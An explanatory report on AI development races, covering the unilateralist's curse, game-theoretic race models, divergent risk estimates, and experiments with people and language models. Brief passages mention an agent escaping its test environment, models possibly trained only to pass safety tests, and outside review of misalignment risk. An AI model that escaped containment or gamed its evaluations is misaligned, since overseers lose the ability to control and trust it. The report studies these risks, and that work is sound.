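The most detailed outside examinations concern Anthropic. In an October 2026 review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They thought the evidence in Anthropic's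 report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out dangerous goals, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capability, it should also be low for any rival whose models are about as capable. The review is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it suggests that the risk will grow as the models improve. Anthropic did raise its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August, according to The Next Web.

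The October review was also fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access to private data for a second review in November, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

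Reviews of one company cannot show how it compares with others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards a comparison, as it examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR describes the exercise as a pilot, and no Chinese developer took part.

Even a complete set of such reviews could help a developer estimate only how dangerous each company's present models are, not how dangerous future models would be in the last months of a race or how much rivals would slow down if the developer left. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but Cotra points out that training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. In the example, a developer makes the world safer by staying if its own risk is 10% and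 more dangerous if its own risk is 20%, but no existing test can distinguish between those two levels of risk.

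## When developers disagree about the risk

Without a test that could settle how dangerous a project is, developers have to rely on their own judgement, and some will judge the risk lower than others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several parties could take a step that affects everyone. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, whether the step is taken depends on the party with the most favourable opinion of it, not on their average judgement.

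"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. In a real case, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

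### How the curse works

Suppose the true value of building a technology is −1, so nobody should build it. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer builds if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error above +1, which has a probability of 16%.

With five developers whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one builds is

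1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%.

Suppose five developers each estimate the value of a technology and build it if their estimate is positive. The true value is −1, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one builds is 58%, and with ten developers it is 82%, even though none of them is selfish or biased towards building. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five would almost certainly build, so excessive caution by the others would do no harm. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, therefore leads to too much building rather than too little.

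Real developers' errors are correlated because developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. The table shows what happens with five developers as this correlation rises from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors).

| Correlation | At least one developer builds | The average of their estimates favours building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
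| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

When developers' errors are correlated, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but pooling their risk estimates is also less useful. Five developers who all make the same error are no more likely than one to build the technology when they shouldn't, and comparing their estimates won't reveal the error.

AI models are an extreme case of correlated judgement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Many of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. A developer that asked ten models would probably learn little more than from asking one.

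### When one party can block a good technology

The curse also applies when any one party can block a technology. If the true value is +1 and five parties can each block it, the probability that at least one wrongly does so is also 58%. The most pessimistic party decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

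| Who can act alone | Whose estimate decides | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any company may build | The most optimistic company's | Building a harmful technology |
| Any national regulator may permit building in its own country | The most optimistic regulator's | Building a harmful technology |
| Any country may veto building anywhere | The most pessimistic country's | Blocking a good technology |
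| Any country may stay out of a ban | The most optimistic country's | Building a harmful technology |

A regulator ends the unilateralist's curse among the companies it controls, because its estimate of the risk replaces theirs. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, if everyone defers to national law, the same problem arises between countries.

The effect of an international veto depends on what the parties can veto. If every country must give permission before anyone builds, the most pessimistic country decides. Most treaties work differently. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) notes that an agreement needs every party's signature to form, while any one party can usually withdraw. A country that thought AI was safe could refuse to sign a ban or leave it later, so the most optimistic country would again decide. People who worry that an international agreement would be too cautious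 may have the first kind of veto in mind, while people who worry that it would be too weak may be thinking of the second.

### Remedies and their problems

Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias, and they discuss several ways to do this.

The most obvious response to disagreement about the risk is for developers to share information and arguments before deciding. That takes time, the developers may not all know of one another, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share. Disagreement can also survive full discussion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. Guests who disagreed about the existential risk rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree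 about what AI can do now, but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. The paper adds that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence.

A developer can also correct its estimate for excess optimism without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else would build, and in that case everyone else has reached a less favourable view. Bidders at an auction have the same problem. The winner is usually the one who overestimated the item most, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimates.

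Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for technologies that are as likely to be good as bad, when a typical error in estimating a technology's value is as large as a typical value. With four developers, each should build only if its estimate is above 1. For a technology worth −1, this lowers the probability that someone builds it from 50% to 9%. For a technology worth +1, the probability falls only from almost 100% to 94%, so the extra caution does little harm.

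To make this correction, a developer has to know roughly how many others could build and how reliable their estimates are. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that if every developer reasoned this way and held back, their restraint would reveal nothing about their opinions, so each would again have reason to trust its own. The post describes a solution in which each optimist goes ahead only some of the time, at random. With 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, and who think both kinds of mistake equally bad, an optimist should act about 15% of the time. This reduces the probability that someone takes a harmful step from 99% to about 43%, whereas a majority vote would reduce it to 2%.

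People also correct too little in practice. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) uses results from a laboratory experiment in which people bid 3.78 on average when the rational bid was about 3.00. When they should have corrected upwards, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. Experienced organisations may do better. The forum post cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally.

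The remaining option is for each developer to keep its own opinion but let the group decide. With five independent developers and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly favour building only 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar with the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until they agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

But a developer might take part in a vote and then ignore the result. A vote among developers also excludes nearly everyone whom the technology would affect. And deferring to the group can suppress valuable dissent. If Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to his colleagues, for example, he would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the cases in which dissent turned out well. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's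 Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that a habit of deferring could also strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose bosses would otherwise fall out.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks many institutions already deal with the curse. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little damage, because later trials will probably reveal the side effects. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

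### How widely estimates differ

The curse is stronger when estimates vary more, and estimates of AI risk vary very widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the question that Kauk later put to AI models. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Prominent people's estimates differ just as much. The table combines figures from *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

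| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | Existential catastrophe |

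These estimates differ partly because people are predicting different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Hinton also warns that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

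Even so, the survey shows that the answer can depend on how the estimates are pooled. In the earlier example, the break-even risk was about 9%. At least half the researchers gave an estimate of 5% or less, so a majority vote based on their estimates would favour building. But at the mean estimate of 16.2%, building has an expected value of −78. If every researcher's estimate deserves equal weight, an expected-value calculation would use the mean.

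### Who becomes a developer

The people who develop a risky technology tend to be those who think the risk is low. Suppose ten equally well-informed people consider starting an AI company. Five think the risk of catastrophe is 2% and five think it is 18%. If the break-even risk is 9%, only the first five go ahead. A poll of the founders would then put the risk at 2%, although the average estimate among all ten people was 10%, and building at that risk has a negative expected value. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as an objection to voting only among those able to act, since some people are unable to act because they decided years ago that the project was a bad idea.

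Self-selection can also push estimates up. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. People who worry about AI are more likely to choose safety research, and studying the subject may make them worry more. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most from an AI safety fellowship, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) estimated 50.5% on average before the event, three times the researchers' average on a slightly different question.

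Amodei and Musk run AI companies, yet their estimates of the risk are several times the median researcher's. They may be optimistic about the difference their own companies make rather than about the technology's safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has explained his participation by saying that the race would happen without him. People who think that joining would make the race more dangerous are more likely to stay out, or to leave, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Self-selection may therefore distort developers' estimates of their marginal risk more than their estimates of the absolute risk.

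Money could distort both. Axios reported that Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, which gives anyone with a stake in it a reason to believe that continuing is justified. In Field's survey, though, the difference between industry and academia is small enough to be due to chance. It is also unclear which way money would bias people, because some dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing meant to make the product sound powerful.

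### What rivals' decisions reveal

A developer that is unsure about the risk might be reassured when its rivals go ahead, but how much reassurance is justified depends on why they did. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and that each of four rivals judges this correctly 75% of the time. If all four proceed on independent judgement, the probability that the risk is acceptable rises to 99%. If one judged for itself and the other three followed so as not to fall behind, it rises only to 75%. If all four would have proceeded whatever they believed, it stays at 50%.

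AI companies seem closer to the last two cases. Anthropic kept building while Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI also kept building, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes Altman saying that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Their decisions to continue are therefore poor evidence that either man thought the pace was safe, and their statements are better evidence that they did not.

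The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on similar reasoning. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's atomic project. It would have been wrong to infer from his decision that he thought the weapon safe for the world. He later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

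If developers take one another's progress as a sign that the risk is low, they could all become more confident without anyone learning anything about it. A developer would learn more by asking its rivals whether they would still build if everyone else stopped.

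## Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem

Some developers would stop building if their rivals did, while others would use the chance to pull ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game), each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if the other races. An agreement to stop is hard to keep in a prisoner's dilemma because each side gains by breaking it. In an assurance game, each side will keep the agreement if it is confident that the other will.

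People who oppose a pause often assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. A game with two players and three numbers can show when each side is right.

### The two-player game

Two countries each choose whether to race towards a powerful technology or to pause. If neither races, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W. But if either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case neither wins and each gets −C.

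Suppose the rival races. If the country races too, its chances of winning and losing cancel out, so its expected value is −pC. If it pauses, it loses unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected value is −(1 − p)W − pC. Racing is better by (1 − p)W, which is positive whenever p is below 1.

Now suppose the rival pauses. Pausing too is worth 0, while racing is worth (1 − p)W − pC. Racing is therefore better only when

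p < W / (W + C).

This is the earlier break-even formula, with W as the benefit and C as the loss. A country whose rival has paused faces the same choice as a decision-maker without rivals.

If W is 1 and C is 4, the threshold is 20%. The table shows what one country can expect above and below it.

| What happens | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country races | +0.5 | −0.5 |
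| Both race | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Only the rival races | −1.3 | −1.9 |

At a risk of 10%, a country does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.5 instead of 0) or races (−0.4 instead of −1.3), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a country that races against a pausing rival gets −0.5 instead of 0, so the game is an assurance game.

Even in the assurance game, pausing is better only if the probability that the rival also pauses is above (1 − p)W / pC. This threshold is 58% when the risk is 30% and 25% when the risk is 50%.

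The 20% threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has paused. Fear of losing is therefore not evidence that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean a country needs more confidence that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, at −4 instead of −1, a country facing a 30% risk would have to be 78% sure that its rival would pause, up from 58%.

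In this simplified game, the countries choose once, at the same time, and agree about every number. Nobody else can build the technology, and an accident is equally likely whoever wins.

The game also treats the winner's gain as an equal loss for the other side. If losing were worth 0 instead of −1, perhaps because the loser shared in new medicines, both countries would prefer a race to a mutual pause at any risk below 11%, and there would be no dilemma.

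Finally, the example assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If one racer alone carried a 20% risk and a second raised the total above 40%, a country would do better to pause even if its rival raced.

### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model of an AI race, in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy all the value for everyone.

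Hostility between teams also varies from case to case. At a hostility of 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as winning. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the result that, when teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is its lead in capability divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

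If the leader is 0.3 ahead and hostility is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would prefer to cut its safety work and win. At a hostility of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3.

The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from the formula in Bova and colleagues' paper.

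| Hostility | Maximum capability | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous with more teams because the top two are usually closer in skill. Raising the maximum skill a team can have makes the race safer, since differences in skill then matter more than differences in caution.

Information about rivals also increases the danger, a result that *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. With two teams, a hostility of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 67% if every team knows every team's capability. Teams that know they are nearly equal give up almost all their safety, and this outweighs the extra care a team takes when it knows it is far ahead.

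Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits it makes. If each of two fully hostile teams pledged half its winnings to causes that both valued as highly as their own success, their effective hostility would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the risk from 67% to 42%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

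### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger, however large, would not make both sides hold back, because each side would suffer the catastrophe whether it or its rival deployed the technology.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 to whichever side deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it reduces a side's payoff by 10 and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that reduces each side's payoff by 1,000.

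Deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

Letting the rival deploy first: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Deploying first is better by 70. If the loss from the catastrophe were 2,000 instead, the two values would be −330 and −400, and the difference would still be 70, because the expected loss is the same in both cases and cancels out.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which deploying first is better than coming second but still has a negative expected value. In the example, the region covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 262.5. Doubling the loss from the catastrophe raises the upper limit to 512.5, so more races fall within the region.

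The algebra is correct, but it covers only the case in which the rival will deploy. If neither side deployed, each would get 0, while a side that deployed alone would get −130, so a side that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The claim that danger cannot deter anyone depends on that assumption.

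Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after one of its agents escaped from a test environment, is some evidence against this. But OpenAI gave up time on training and testing, which is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a rival deploy a decisive technology first.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could require a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible for an existential catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser, who in the example would have to receive about 49% of it.

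### Why a moratorium might suit both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses works with maximum safety and causes no catastrophe, but is less likely to win. Two equally capable states that both pause each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one pauses, the racing state's chance rises to 82% when speed largely decides the outcome.

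The choice also depends on the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage over the loser, and the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how large that harm must be before a state prefers to pause.

| State's position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
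| Equal to its rival, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal, and the loser gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal, winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning a race | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance of winning a race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The two equal states in the top row both race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

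The problem is different when one state is ahead. At a cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, and the follower races because that is its best chance to overtake. Above 3.6, both pause.

A state in this model can prefer to pause while its rival races, because it still has some chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. A state never has this preference in the simple two-player game, and has it in Tan's model only when the expected prize is smaller than the cost of deploying. The result depends on the generous assumption that a pause makes the technology completely safe. The "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a ban, since one state still ends up with superintelligence.

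Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that began that year. This evidence is weak. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and public worry does not show that any government rates the harm above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

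Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, found that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. In the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI, and both suffer a shared loss if either accelerates.

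Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the shared harm is below 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is above 24, the game is an assurance game, and both can stably keep to the normal pace.

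Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is a judgement about present conditions, since the model allows both outcomes.

They also consider a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it for many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. With a shared cost of 10, the advantage of accelerating alone is 14 in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, a mutual normal pace is stable only if it earns each country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 14 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, because a country would normally expect to earn more from faster AI progress.

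The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Model | If only one side holds back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple two-player game | It loses, and the risk stays the same | A mutual pause can become stable |
| Armstrong and colleagues | It probably loses to a less careful team | Teams take more care, because losing seems less bad by comparison |
| Tan | It loses, and the risk stays the same | None |
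| Roussel and colleagues | It may still win, and would then be safe | A mutual pause becomes stable, and eventually a pause by one side |
| Abraham and colleagues | It probably comes second and still pays the shared cost | A mutual normal pace can become stable |

Tan and the RAND researchers agree that a country should race if its rival is certain to race. They disagree about whether the rival's choice is still open. If it is, a higher estimate of the danger can change what both sides do. If the rival has already decided to race, the only things that can help are a change in the payoffs or some way for a country's own caution to reduce the risk.

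### Whether racing serves a country's interests

All these models take the value of winning as given. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect a race to end badly. People who want the United States to race generally assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that other governments understand this.

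If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. They consider three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be close and leave little time for safety work. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing countries regularly started a military conflict.

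They also argue that if winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, losing control of AI is more likely. Other countries could keep up if AI improved slowly, so one country could gain such an advantage only if AI improved very fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn that victory could end democracy in the winning country by giving the few people in charge of the system overwhelming power over everyone else.

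Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. These payoffs illustrate their conclusion but do not prove it. With W at 1 and C at 4, a government that estimated the combined danger at 10% would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government cares only about its own country's survival and still races. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. So it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

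Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. In the two-player game, halving the value of winning from 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20% to 11%, so a smaller danger is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Deterrence, one alternative to racing, would limit what a winner could do to the loser. Suppose the risk is 20% with only one racer. If losing has a payoff of -1, a country does better to stay out when joining would raise the risk above 40%. If deterrence changes that payoff to -0.2, the threshold falls to 31%.

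If the winner's advantage would be modest, this argument is stronger, because a country gains less by racing, but Katzke and Futerman's is weaker, because the country's rivals have less reason to go to war over the technology. A critic can't answer both arguments by insisting that the prize is enormous, because that would strengthen Katzke and Futerman's case.

In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also realise how much power was at stake. In the two-player game, W would then rise along with C. If both doubled, the threshold would stay at 20%. But a government that took AGI more seriously might also raise its estimate of p. If that estimate rose from 10% to 30%, the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game even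 though the prize had doubled.

Another common objection is that China would not stop. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to a call for a ban by pointing out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That is a good reason not to pause alone, as one would expect in an assurance game, but it is little evidence of whether China would keep racing if the United States had verifiably stopped.

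### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk of this depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending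 on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Being ahead made people more cautious only when both players had just played safe, and this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

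They also built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, it predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people's behaviour hardly changed. The model fits the data best when its simulated players choose largely at random, so it explains little of what people did.

The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about a pause is that only a winner could suffer a setback, or both players if they tied, while a loser kept their earnings. Coming second therefore protected a player, which it would not do in a shared catastrophe. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, a single unsafe choice was also enough to beat an opponent who always played safe, and it carried only a 10% chance of a setback. Its expected payoff was about 99, compared with 59 if both players always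 played safe. The experiment suggests that people match an opponent's risk-taking, but it did not test whether they would race if the danger threatened both sides.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game, with 60 players per model. The table shows how often the models chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
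|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people's choices depended mostly on what the opponent had just done, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Most of the other models kept to a few patterns of play. GPT-5.4-nano's play was more varied, and people's play covered every pattern the researchers identified.

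The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to play an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the least, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These figures are therefore poor evidence of how AI systems would advise a government or company in a real race.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model's understanding in detail, but did not report the same test for the seven models in the table. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

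In further races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither became steadily less safe as rivals were added, unlike teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the results cannot isolate the effect of more competitors.

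## How monitoring and trust change a race

In a single-move game, a country that pauses while its rival races cannot change course afterwards. Real developers choose repeatedly. If one stops, its rivals may notice and stop too, and if they don't, it may be able to start again. The result then depends on how soon each side learns what the other is doing, and on how confident each is that the other would respond to a pause by pausing too.

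At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and examines why such coordination is hard.

### Stopping in plain view

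The model has two identical firms. Each advances its technology at the same speed until it stops, and it can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate of a catastrophe depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

If a firm's rival has stopped, another year of progress would raise all the firm's later profits by some percentage but would also put all of them at risk. The firm should therefore continue while the percentage gain is larger than the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the percentage gain equals the hazard rate.

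Suppose the gain is 8% a year at first and falls by one percentage point each year, while the hazard starts at 1% a year and rises by one point each year. The rates are equal when

8 − t = 1 + t,

so the firms stop after 3.5 years, when both rates are 4.5%.

The proof works backwards from that date. If firm A has stopped and firm B is still active, any further progress would bring B a gain of less than 4.5% at a hazard of more than 4.5%, so B stops at once. A can foresee that B will follow if it stops. If A continued, it would do worse than by stopping, even in the best case, where B stayed where it was. A therefore stops. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, as long as they all see one another's decisions.

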